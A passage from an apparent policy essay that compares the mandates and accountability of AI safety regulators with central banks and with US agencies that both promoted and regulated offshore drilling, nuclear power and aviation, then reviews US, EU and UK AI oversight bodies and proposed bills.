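Consequences were weaker still. Orr received another five-year term around the time of the bank's 2022 review, when inflation was far above target. The committee recorded no dissents during the pandemic, so Parliament could not see which members had wanted to act sooner.

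So the second goal made the standard harder to apply, as the critics predict. But the bank could have escaped punishment without it, and repealing it did not by itself improve the reviews or create penalties for failure.

### How much of this exists for AI

| What helps outsiders judge a central bank | Nearest equivalent for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Official figures on inflation and unemployment, published on a schedule | Safety tests, with no agreed measure of the risk of catastrophe |
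| A numerical inflation target | Thresholds that companies write for themselves, such as OpenAI's "critical" level |
| Regular published forecasts | Occasional personal estimates, such as Paul Christiano's |
| Public hearings before a legislature | Regular meetings between OpenAI and California's attorney general, and testimony when someone sues |
| Published votes at some banks, including the Fed and the Bank of England | None for OpenAI's safety committee, which keeps most of its decisions secret |
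| Interest rates that the bank can change within weeks | Models that a company can withdraw, although it can't undo the harm they have done |

The biggest difference is that inflation is easier to measure than AI safety. If a central bank lets prices run out of control, everyone can see it in the figures within months. An AI company can be reckless for years without an accident. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 10% chance, and outsiders think a company is equally likely to be either. After one year without a catastrophe, they should put the chance that it is careless at 48%, and after five such years, still at 38%. An AI overseer could therefore defend almost any record by pointing out that nothing had happened yet.

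Safety test results arrive sooner, but they are closer to forecasts than to inflation figures. They measure what a model did under test conditions. The model's developer often designs and runs the tests itself, whereas a central bank doesn't collect the price data the public uses to judge it.

Central banks can also learn from mistakes. New Zealand's committee kept interest rates too low, then raised them and brought inflation down. Hazledine estimates that the tightening led to the loss of more than 50,000 jobs, but the country could try again with better forecasts. If someone used an AI model to build a weapon, the model's overseers would have no such opportunity. This weakens the case for letting an AI board learn the right balance between safety and profit from experience, at least for the worst risks.

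Central bankers do not earn more when they keep interest rates low, but many directors of AI companies own shares and would gain from an early release. It is therefore more dangerous to let these directors leave unstated how much weight they give safety against profit. Anthropic's trustees, like central bankers, have no such stake.

AI overseers have an easier job than central banks in one way. A central bank has to set one interest rate for the whole economy, so helping one goal can hurt the other. A board whose model has failed a safety test could release it only to vetted customers, switch off the dangerous feature, or sell an older model while engineers fix the fault. Each option gives up less profit than a complete delay. A forum could therefore ask whether the board had looked for a safer way to earn most of the money, without deciding how much safety is worth.

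The comparison with central banks works best for failures that happen often enough to count, such as a chatbot giving users dangerous medical advice. A regulator could publish the failure rate every quarter, set a target and call a company's directors to explain each missed target. For rare disasters, agencies that oversee nuclear plants and aircraft are a closer comparison, and some of those agencies once had to promote the industries they regulated.

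## Regulators that both promoted and policed an industry

Governments that want an industry to grow have often made one agency responsible for both promoting it and keeping it safe. Such an agency knows the technology and can plan permits and inspections together, but it may also go easy on companies whose success is part of its job. The United States has separated the two jobs in offshore oil, nuclear power and aviation, but in July 2026 it partly reversed the separation in offshore oil.

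### Revenue, leasing and safety under one roof

Before 1982, two agencies in the US Department of the Interior shared responsibility for offshore oil. One leased the seabed to oil companies. The other, the US Geological Survey, regulated drilling and collected royalties, the government's share of the oil's value. The Geological Survey cared more about science than about royalties, and some companies took oil without reporting it. The two agencies also duplicated some work and left gaps. In 1982 James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, gave all three jobs to a new agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS).

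Watt wanted to lease a billion acres of seabed within five years. By 2010 MMS was collecting about $13 billion a year, according to *Case Study*, a teaching case about the agency (Mulligan, 2011).

MMS's safety work had not kept pace with offshore drilling. After inflation, the budget for its offshore programme had fallen from nearly $250 million in 1982 to less than $180 million, while yearly oil production in the Gulf of Mexico had roughly tripled and moved into much deeper water. The agency had 55 inspectors for more than 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Its New Orleans office had one engineer to review several hundred drilling applications a year, and the law allowed 30 days for each. Some inspectors relied on the companies to explain new equipment to them. Oil companies often hired away the agency's best people, sometimes at two or three times their salary. An agency that inspects AI companies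 could easily have the same problems.

Some of the staff were also too close to the industry. One inspector inspected a company's rigs four times while negotiating for a job there. He had found violations on the company's rigs before, but he recorded none in those four inspections. MMS also accepted an oil-spill plan from BP that wrongly listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals, as The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported.

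On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission that investigated wrote that the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). But the commission named bad management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean as the underlying cause, according to *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (McCoy, 2011). Both findings can be true, since the companies made the mistakes and a regulator exists partly to catch them.

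### The split and its partial reversal

On 19 May 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". A separate revenue office opened that October. A year later, the department split leasing and safety between two new bureaus.

The revenue office remains separate, but on 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the other two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. His order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says the bureaus had duplicated each other's managers and computer systems and spent too much effort on coordination. The order keeps the safety rules the department adopted after the spill and promises a larger, more modern inspection programme. It also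 presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, a goal separate from safety.

The national commission faulted both the companies' operations and the way MMS was organised, although according to the order, reviews of the disaster blamed only the operations.

*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated offshore regulation after the spill think the merger could harm safety. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), sees it as a long-discussed effort to improve efficiency that was not driven by pressure from the oil industry. In August the agency's acting head, Matt Giacona, was about to leave for Halliburton, one of the three companies the commission had faulted (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing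 leaving for Halliburton*). This is the kind of career path that worried critics of MMS, though it doesn't show that he had favoured the company.

The new agency's director has a year to report on safety measures, but the report goes to the interior secretary, who also wants more drilling. Senior Democrats have asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate the merger, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). The GAO would be a better forum, in Bovens's sense, because it has no production goal.

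### How agencies with several jobs perform

MMS could be an unrepresentative case, because people remember the agencies that failed and seldom study combined agencies that avoided major failures. Carrigan (2012) therefore compared 144 US federal agencies in the dissertation *Structured to Fail?*.

The White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used the part of each rating that measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether a programme had achieved its goals. He averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. He counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. He also used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

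| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored about nine points lower than all the other agencies taken together. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap stayed about the same when Carrigan controlled for agencies' funding and for either their political leanings or the departments they belonged to.

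This supports critics of dual mandates, but not their usual explanation, that combined agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work. If that were so, their regulatory programmes should have scored worse than their other programmes, but the two kinds scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2. Confusion about goals doesn't explain much of the gap either, since allowing for the survey answers shrank it by only about a seventh.

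The scores have weaknesses. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute points out that the executive branch was rating its own programmes, and that a regulator could score well by efficiently destroying an industry. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. A bigger problem for this question is that Carrigan's category covers any regulator with a second type of programme, such as research or grants, even if it did not promote the companies it regulated. The other study of federal agencies described earlier is more relevant because it traced much of the trouble to programmes that support and restrain the same target.

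Comparing agencies also cannot show what would happen if a government split one of them. Carrigan suspects that governments often combine jobs because the tasks need a lot of coordination, and such work would be hard to do well under any structure.

### Political demand for drilling

Carrigan's history of MMS examines two possible conflicts: between revenue and safety, and between leasing and safety.

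He finds little sign that revenue corrupted inspections. The revenue unit was in Colorado, while most of the offshore staff worked near the Gulf, and the two groups had different skills and separate computer systems. They were so detached that the offshore staff often failed to pass on the production figures the revenue auditors needed. Regulators who were bending the rules to bring in money would presumably have been more help in collecting it. The worst of the agency's scandals also involved the revenue unit, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* notes, although inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts too.

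In the 1990s, Congress let the Minerals Management Service (MMS) keep part of the rent that companies paid on their leases. Critics emphasized this decision, but companies paid rent only on leases that were not yet producing oil, so an agency that wanted the money had a reason to delay drilling. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

Revenue probably did weaken safety in less dramatic ways. Before that decision, each extra dollar in the revenue unit's budget was associated with about two dollars less for the offshore unit. Mulligan reports that every MMS director for at least 15 years admitted that revenue had dominated their attention. Both problems could occur without any inspector ignoring a fault. A separate safety agency would at least have had its director's full attention, so Carrigan's argument is more convincing about the inspectors than about the agency's leaders.

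Leasing and safety were much closer together, in one division whose staff worked with each other constantly. Carrigan accepts that these goals could conflict, and argues that drilling took priority because politicians and the public wanted it to.

The agency's behaviour over time supports him. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush banned drilling in many areas, and MMS closed its Atlantic office, shrank its operations in Alaska and the Pacific, and bought back leases it had sold in waters off Florida. The demands on it changed from the mid-1990s, when Congress cut royalties to encourage deep-water drilling. This led to record lease sales in 1997 and 1998, and in 2006 Congress ordered MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf within a year. The Clinton administration gave the agency awards for regulating cooperatively. Congress held no hearings focused on how MMS regulated offshore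 safety. MMS and the industry began discussing standards for companies' safety management in 1991, but MMS left them voluntary, and they became compulsory only after the spill.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) combined leasing with safety throughout, so that combination can't explain why it restrained drilling in one period and sped it up in another. A separate safety agency would have faced the same Congress and the same 30-day limit on permits. Carrigan concludes that it is unclear how a single-purpose regulator would have behaved differently, though he grants that separating the two functions might have given officials some protection from political pressure.

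Placing the scientists in a separate agency might also have made the pressure on them easier to see. Some scientists at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) complained that managers routinely overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. These disagreements mostly stayed inside MMS because the scientists and managers both worked there. If the scientists had worked for another agency, Congress could have read their objections and asked the drilling agency to answer them.

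### Having another agency watch

In *Too Many Things to Do*, published the year before the spill, Biber (2009), a law professor at Berkeley, applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to government. The paper concludes that agencies neglect hard-to-measure goals that conflict with easily measured ones. This can happen even when officials are honest and want what Congress wants, because Congress judges them by what it can see.

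MMS fits the prediction well. Its revenue was easy to measure, but the only visible result of good safety work was an absence of spills. In 1997 a senior official, Chris Oynes, ran a lease sale that raised $824 million, and the next year he received a presidential award. Scientists at the agency complained that managers judged them partly on whether they met deadlines for approving leases and drilling. Oynes told colleagues for years that a spill was "all but impossible", and judging by the record until 2010, he had little reason to think otherwise.

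Ranking an agency's goals solves only part of the problem. The National Park Service must put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment, but as Biber points out, it still has to decide how much building for tourists to allow.

Congress can take such decisions back, order an agency to find better measures, or split it. Biber thinks splitting is often impractical because the goals are entangled, and that agencies may resist changes to their culture. The alternative is to leave the agency whole and have another agency monitor it. Biber calls this "agency as lobbyist" when the monitor can only comment on decisions, and "agency as regulator" when it can make binding rulings. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to ensure their actions do not drive a species to extinction, and members of the public can sue to enforce this. Stronger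 monitoring protects the neglected goal better but causes more delay and litigation.

The Fish and Wildlife Service watched MMS too. Mulligan describes its power as the weaker kind, since it could request changes to environmental assessments but not prevent drilling. In 2007 it wrote to MMS agreeing that drilling posed a "low" risk to critical habitat. The Service had no leases to sell, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain its agreement. More likely, neither agency had a good way to estimate the risk of an event that had not happened for decades. The power to block drilling would have made no difference while the Service agreed with MMS. A second agency watching AI companies would likewise need its own tests, not just the right to comment on the first agency's.

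### Nuclear power after 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe. Carrigan recounts in *Structured to Fail?* how critics complained for years that its rules were too weak to prevent a disaster. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan similarly moved nuclear safety out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

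The split in the United States did not immediately change how the regulator worked. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and kept working as they had there.

Later critics made the opposite complaint. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of having less nuclear power. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two of those authorised since had begun commercial operation.

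These figures exaggerate the regulator's influence. In the 1970s and 1980s, power companies cancelled dozens of planned reactors as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, and for decades hardly any applied to build another. The two newer reactors, in Georgia, got their licences in 2012, but the second did not start operating commercially until 2024, mostly because of construction problems. But the critics are right that a regulator judged only on safety has reason to refuse too much.

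Congress responded in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which told the commission to rewrite its mission statement. The commission must now regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting civilian nuclear power or its benefits to society. This is weaker than a duty to promote the industry, but it moves the commission from a single safety mandate towards balancing safety against those benefits, because the Act does not define which limits are unnecessary. Commissioners will have to explain why refusing a reactor was justified despite the lost benefits, and they will have a new argument for approving a risky one.

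Investigators found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission too close to the industry in 1979, and critics found it too strict in the early 2020s. It had a safety mandate both times, so the number of goals in its mandate did not determine how cautious it was.

### Aviation after 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to encourage air travel as well as to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. That autumn Congress changed the law to make safety the agency's highest priority, and replaced its duty to encourage "air commerce" with a duty to encourage the safety of air commerce.

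Congress changed the wording of the FAA's mandate but did not reorganise the agency. Legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to correct a public perception of conflict and did not expect the agency to reorganise. The 2000 edition of the US Code, as quoted by Biber, still told the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", and in 2009 Biber listed the FAA among agencies with conflicting goals.

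Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had left much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Congress had encouraged this practice for years and expanded it in a law signed less than four weeks before the first crash. After that crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

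These decisions can be explained without a duty to promote aviation. The FAA lacked the staff and expertise to do all the work itself, and grounding a popular aircraft is disruptive and embarrassing for any regulator. The case shows that oversight can fail seriously even when the statute puts safety first, but it doesn't show that the 1996 change was useless. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without an accident that killed more than one person, but flying also became much safer in other rich countries, so that record can't be attributed to the new wording.

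### What happens after a split

Governments usually split regulators after a disaster. Since disasters are rare, the years after a split will nearly always look better than the year before it, even if the split achieved nothing.

Suppose a combined agency has a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and splitting it might cut the chance to 1%. The offshore leasing and safety bureaus were separate for almost 15 years. The chance of getting through 15 years without a disaster is 74% if the split made no difference and 86% if it halved the risk. Someone who at first thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after 15 quiet years, be only 54% sure that the split had worked.

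Splitting a regulator also tends to coincide with other reforms. After 2010 the Interior Department set stricter standards for the devices that stop blowouts, made safety management systems compulsory and expanded its capacity to inspect rigs. Any of these could have reduced the risk without the split. The 2026 merger undoes part of the split but keeps the rules, so it may help to separate the effects of the two. The department carries out about 12,000 offshore inspections a year. A fall in inspections or penalties, or a rise in permits approved over inspectors' objections, would show up much sooner than another spill.

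The gaps before 1982 and the trouble with auditing royalties suggest that separation has drawbacks, though these are also hard to measure. Even the plan for Salazar's split said that the leasing and safety bureaus would need "close program coordination".

There is a stronger case that separating promotion from regulation helps hold officials to account than that it prevents disasters. The head of an agency responsible only for safety can't excuse a failure by pointing to record lease sales. But somebody has to ask for an explanation, and in the 15 years before Deepwater Horizon, Congress hardly asked the Minerals Management Service (MMS) about safety.

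## The mandates of today's AI regulators

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills to regulate the most advanced AI models. All three would place the regulator in the Department of Commerce, which has a legal duty to "foster, promote, and develop" the country's commerce. The European Union and Britain have also put their main AI bodies inside departments that want the industry to grow.

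### The American centre and the White House

The Department of Commerce already has a centre that tests AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it without an act of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Most people still know it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new name, which includes "Super Intelligence", probably follows from an executive order that Compton (2026) described in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

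For security, CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities and looks for hidden back doors in foreign systems. Its tasks for industry include helping companies write voluntary standards and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international ones. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists these tasks without ranking them, so CAISI has a balancing mandate. In a 2025 statement announcing the centre, copied on Longterm Wiki, Lutnick promised that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure.

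The two sets of tasks are compatible when CAISI tests a foreign model. It has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and any faults it finds in such a model are useful to security officials and to American competitors. The tasks could conflict if CAISI found a serious fault in an American model. Publishing the finding would warn customers, but it would also hurt the company and give foreign governments a reason to regulate. CAISI could defend publishing it or withholding it by citing one of its tasks.

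CAISI also depends on companies' consent, because it tests their models under voluntary agreements. Its list of tasks gives it no power to demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. If a model failed a company's own safety test, CAISI might never hear about it.

The White House has recently taken a larger role. In October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say the administration now, in effect, requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption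 of state laws* (2026) described federal reviews of new models as voluntary.

This gives the government more power over releases than CAISI's mandate suggests, but it also makes that power harder to check. Congress has not set a standard for approval, so a company refused approval would have no rule to cite in its defense. The public also could not tell whether officials had approved a model because it was safe or because they wanted an American company to stay ahead.

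### Three bills, one department

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

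| Bill | Who tests models | What the developer must satisfy | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | In an emergency |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | A regulator that must approve each advanced model before release | By refusing approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside companies | Safety standards set by the government | When release seems unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |

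All three resemble threshold mandates, but they leave the threshold vague or let officials set it later. In the July version of FRONTIER, the Department of Commerce would step in only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year is alarming, but officials could reasonably disagree about whether it describes an imminent risk. Under MONITOR, the regulator would have a threshold to apply if it may consider only danger when deciding whether to refuse a release, but it would be balancing if it may also consider the benefits.

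The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most to enforce. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models grow more capable and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. But the regulator would choose the limits. Suppose it could cap the yearly chance of a catastrophe at either one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and the stricter cap would delay half of next year's American models. A department that also wants American companies to lead the world would be tempted to choose the looser cap, and every release that met it would be lawful.

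Setting the cap in advance would still be better than deciding case by case. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons, so critics could challenge the number before anyone relied on it. Congress could also define the level itself. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act included "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among its defined terms, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

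None of the three bills appears to rank safety above the Department of Commerce's other aims. The opening lines of the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, give its purpose as "Federal oversight" of advanced AI and do not rank its goals. Obernolte wanted it to protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the country "the global leader in AI", as he put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act talk more about danger. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". But neither that announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions a clause that ranks the commerce secretary's goals.

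They also don't mention any protection from dismissal for the regulator's head. Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to block models would belong to the secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Congress would have trouble protecting a single official, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that it could not do so for the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* states a more basic complaint about the July bill.

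FRONTIER and MONITOR would limit the department's influence over test results by leaving tests to outside organisations. Under the July version of FRONTIER, though, each large developer would hire its own auditor, which would have a reason to be lenient if it wanted to keep the client. The department would license the organisations that judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, so it could presumably drop one that was too lenient. The public would find this hard to check, because the July version also exempts those organisations' reports from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk.

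A point in the Department of Commerce's favor is that it can refuse an industry what it wants, since it already runs export controls that cost American companies sales for the sake of national security. Under the 2018 law behind those controls, officials are to consider the economic effect first and restrict exports "only to the extent necessary". But Nvidia's AI chips have reached China despite the controls. Members of Congress are investigating how, and the commerce secretary is due before a Senate committee on 17 December.

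The bills also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Suppose twenty new models arrive in a year and the staff have time to examine only fifteen. Under MONITOR, the other five would have to wait, and their developers would complain loudly. Under FRONTIER, they would go on sale, and probably nobody would notice unless one did harm. A busy or timid regulator would therefore be too strict under MONITOR and too lenient under FRONTIER, whatever its mandate.

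An earlier bipartisan bill to give CAISI a legal basis would have fined developers $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, which could cost them far more. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

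### The European Union

The AI Act mixes promotion and protection, and the European Commission's 2024 decision setting up the AI Office adds to that mixture. The office, which supervises the most capable models, has to enforce the Act, but also to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. It belongs to the Commission's digital policy department, and at its launch it had one unit for AI safety and another for innovation. It has a balancing mandate much like CAISI's.

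The office's mandate is narrower for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can't avoid these duties by showing that they cost too much.

The Act doesn't define how much systemic risk is too much. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Under the code, developers should go ahead only if the remaining risk is "acceptable", by criteria they write themselves. The Commission can challenge weak criteria, but with no legal limit to enforce, it would have to argue that they were unreasonable.

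Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself, including through access to the source code. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. All these powers are optional, so a commissioner worried about European companies losing access to the best models could decline to use them.

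Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. In the example of the failed safety test, the delay would cost about 3.1% of a year's sales. A company concerned only with money might therefore prefer to risk the fine, especially since a company growing this fast would have had a much smaller turnover the year before. Withdrawal from the European market would deter it more than a fine.

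The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, although a developer's duties for a model already on sale continue while it is available. If engineers find a dangerous fault in an unreleased model that the company uses only for research, the Commission may have to wait until the model goes on the market to act. The SAFE AI Act would cover that case, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally.

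### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to a single mandate. The government set it up in 2023, inside the department responsible for science and technology, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It doesn't have to promote AI companies, though its parent department does.

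The institute is not a regulator. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and it can't make them fix the faults it finds. If it told a developer that a model was dangerous and the developer released the model anyway, ministers could complain publicly, but no AI law would let them stop the release. The institute's clear goal therefore does little for accountability. Parliament can ask whether it found the right faults, but nobody can blame it for a release it had no power to prevent.

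The British regulators that do have legal powers oversee particular uses of AI, such as in factory machinery. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many of them, including the Health and Safety Executive, to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". The government extended this duty to Ofcom, the communications regulator, in 2024.

A duty to have regard to growth only requires regulators to consider it. A safety inspector who thought about the cost to a factory and shut down a dangerous robot anyway would have complied. Official guidance adds that regulators should not pursue growth at the expense of "necessary protections", which seems to rank those protections above growth. But it doesn't define which protections are necessary, so a regulator that gave way to a company could call the protection it dropped unnecessary. The duty adds a mild balancing requirement to mandates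 that were mainly about safety.

Financial regulators have more carefully ranked goals. Before the 2008 crisis, Britain's financial regulator had to consider the country's competitive position. The Treasury later blamed part of the failure to control banks on excessive concern for competitiveness, and Parliament removed the requirement. In 2023 Parliament restored a weaker version. The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which keeps banks sound, must now advance international competitiveness and growth as a "secondary objective", only so far as their main objectives allow.

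A decision in January 2025 shows how much discretion this ranking leaves. The Prudential Regulation Authority postponed by a year, to 2027, international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. It gave competitiveness as one reason, since nobody knew when American banks would face the same rules. The authority could defend the delay under its ranked mandate by judging that British banks would be safe enough in the meantime. That judgement may well have been right, but the law sets no numerical threshold for "safe enough", so an outsider who disagreed could not have proved a breach. An AI regulator whose mandate ranked safety above competitiveness could postpone a testing rule until rival countries adopted it, and defend the delay in the same way.

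*Growing pains*, a 2025 House of Lords committee report on the secondary growth objective, found that the regulators were still too averse to risk and that their slow, unpredictable processes were holding companies back. This is evidence against the fear that any mention of growth in a safety regulator's mandate will come to dominate its work. It also suggests that making growth a secondary objective may do little to reduce excessive caution. However, the committee was reviewing the growth objective, so it had less reason to look for places where the regulators had become too lenient.

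In a letter to the prime minister in January 2025, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority suggested that the government agree on measures of how much failure was tolerable if the authority took more risks for growth. AI regulators may want a similar agreement. An agreed figure would protect officials from being blamed for every accident, but Parliament could still blame them when failures exceeded it.

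### Who can call these bodies to account

| Body and form of mandate | What is the standard? | Who can see the facts? | Who judges? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: balancing | A list of tasks with no order | CAISI and the companies that agree to tests | The commerce secretary and Congress | The secretary can reorganise it |
| Regulators in the three US bills: thresholds, mostly not yet set | An emergency, official approval or future safety standards | The regulator, and outside testers in two bills | The commerce secretary, Congress, and courts if someone sues | The president can dismiss the secretary, and courts can cancel an order |
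| EU AI Office: balancing, with an undefined threshold for the most powerful models | Protection and innovation, and no unacceptable systemic risk | The Commission, which can demand documents and run tests | The European Parliament, and EU courts if someone sues | Parliament can remove only the whole Commission, and courts can cancel a decision |
| UK AI Security Institute: single | Understanding serious risks | The institute, where companies allow it | Ministers and Parliament | Ministers can change its leaders or budget |
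| UK regulators with the growth duty: mildly balancing | Their own duties, with regard to growth | The regulators, within their own fields | Parliament and courts | Courts can cancel a decision |
| UK financial regulators: ranked | Consumer protection or sound banks first, competitiveness second | The regulators, which can demand information | The Treasury, Parliament and courts | The Treasury can replace their leaders, and courts can cancel a decision |

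Most of these bodies are too new to have a record of regulating advanced AI, and the three American regulators do not exist. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and the Act gives it until August 2028 to evaluate how the AI Office is working. CAISI and the AI Security Institute have tested models for longer, but neither can issue orders, so their records can show how well they find faults but not how they would choose between safety and growth. Britain's financial regulators have had their ranked mandate for a little over three years, and no banking crisis has tested it.

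Courts will probably hear more challenges to restrictions on AI models than to failures to restrict them. Under EU law, a company can challenge a Commission decision to restrict its model, but a member of the public who wanted a restriction would usually have to show that the decision affected them individually, which is very hard. Since a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, American courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law unless Congress has given the agency guidelines to follow. A commerce secretary who blocked a model would have to justify the decision to a judge if the company sued, but would usually have to explain only to Congress why they let a dangerous model through.

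## Ways to write a mandate that can be enforced

A commerce secretary who let a dangerous AI model through would be easier to hold accountable if Congress had specified which models to stop. Some people think a clear rule like this matters far more than how many goals the secretary has. Builders have to make a profit and obey the fire code, but they can still be held accountable. The code takes priority over profit, it specifies how many minutes a door must hold back a fire, and an inspector who doesn't work for the builder can stop the job. An AI company's board could be held accountable in the same way if its mandate ranked safety above profit, defined safety in measurable terms, and gave an outsider the power to check.

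This view explains some of the cases better than the number of goals does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a safety mandate both when investigators found it too lax and when critics found it too strict. New Zealand removed its central bank's second goal but added no penalty for missing the first.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions for giving power to officials whom voters can't remove. He argues that legislators should do so only if they can state a goal and check progress towards it, if the public's preferences about the goal are fairly settled, and if politicians would be tempted to abandon it. The officials also need tools they can expect to work. They should not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses, which Tucker reserves for elected politicians.

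Tucker would give an agency a second job only if each job meets these conditions, the two are closely connected, and one agency would do them materially better than two. Even then, each job should have its own committee, and most of its members should sit on no other committee. By that standard, OpenAI's two boards overlap far too much.

AI safety meets some of these conditions. Companies and governments are both tempted by the gains from early releases, and hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. But the tools are unproven, and deciding how much risk to accept for faster medical research is a choice about values. A legislature should therefore set the acceptable level of risk and leave experts to judge whether a model is below it. Tucker had government agencies in mind, though, and if no legislature sets the level, company directors will continue to set it.

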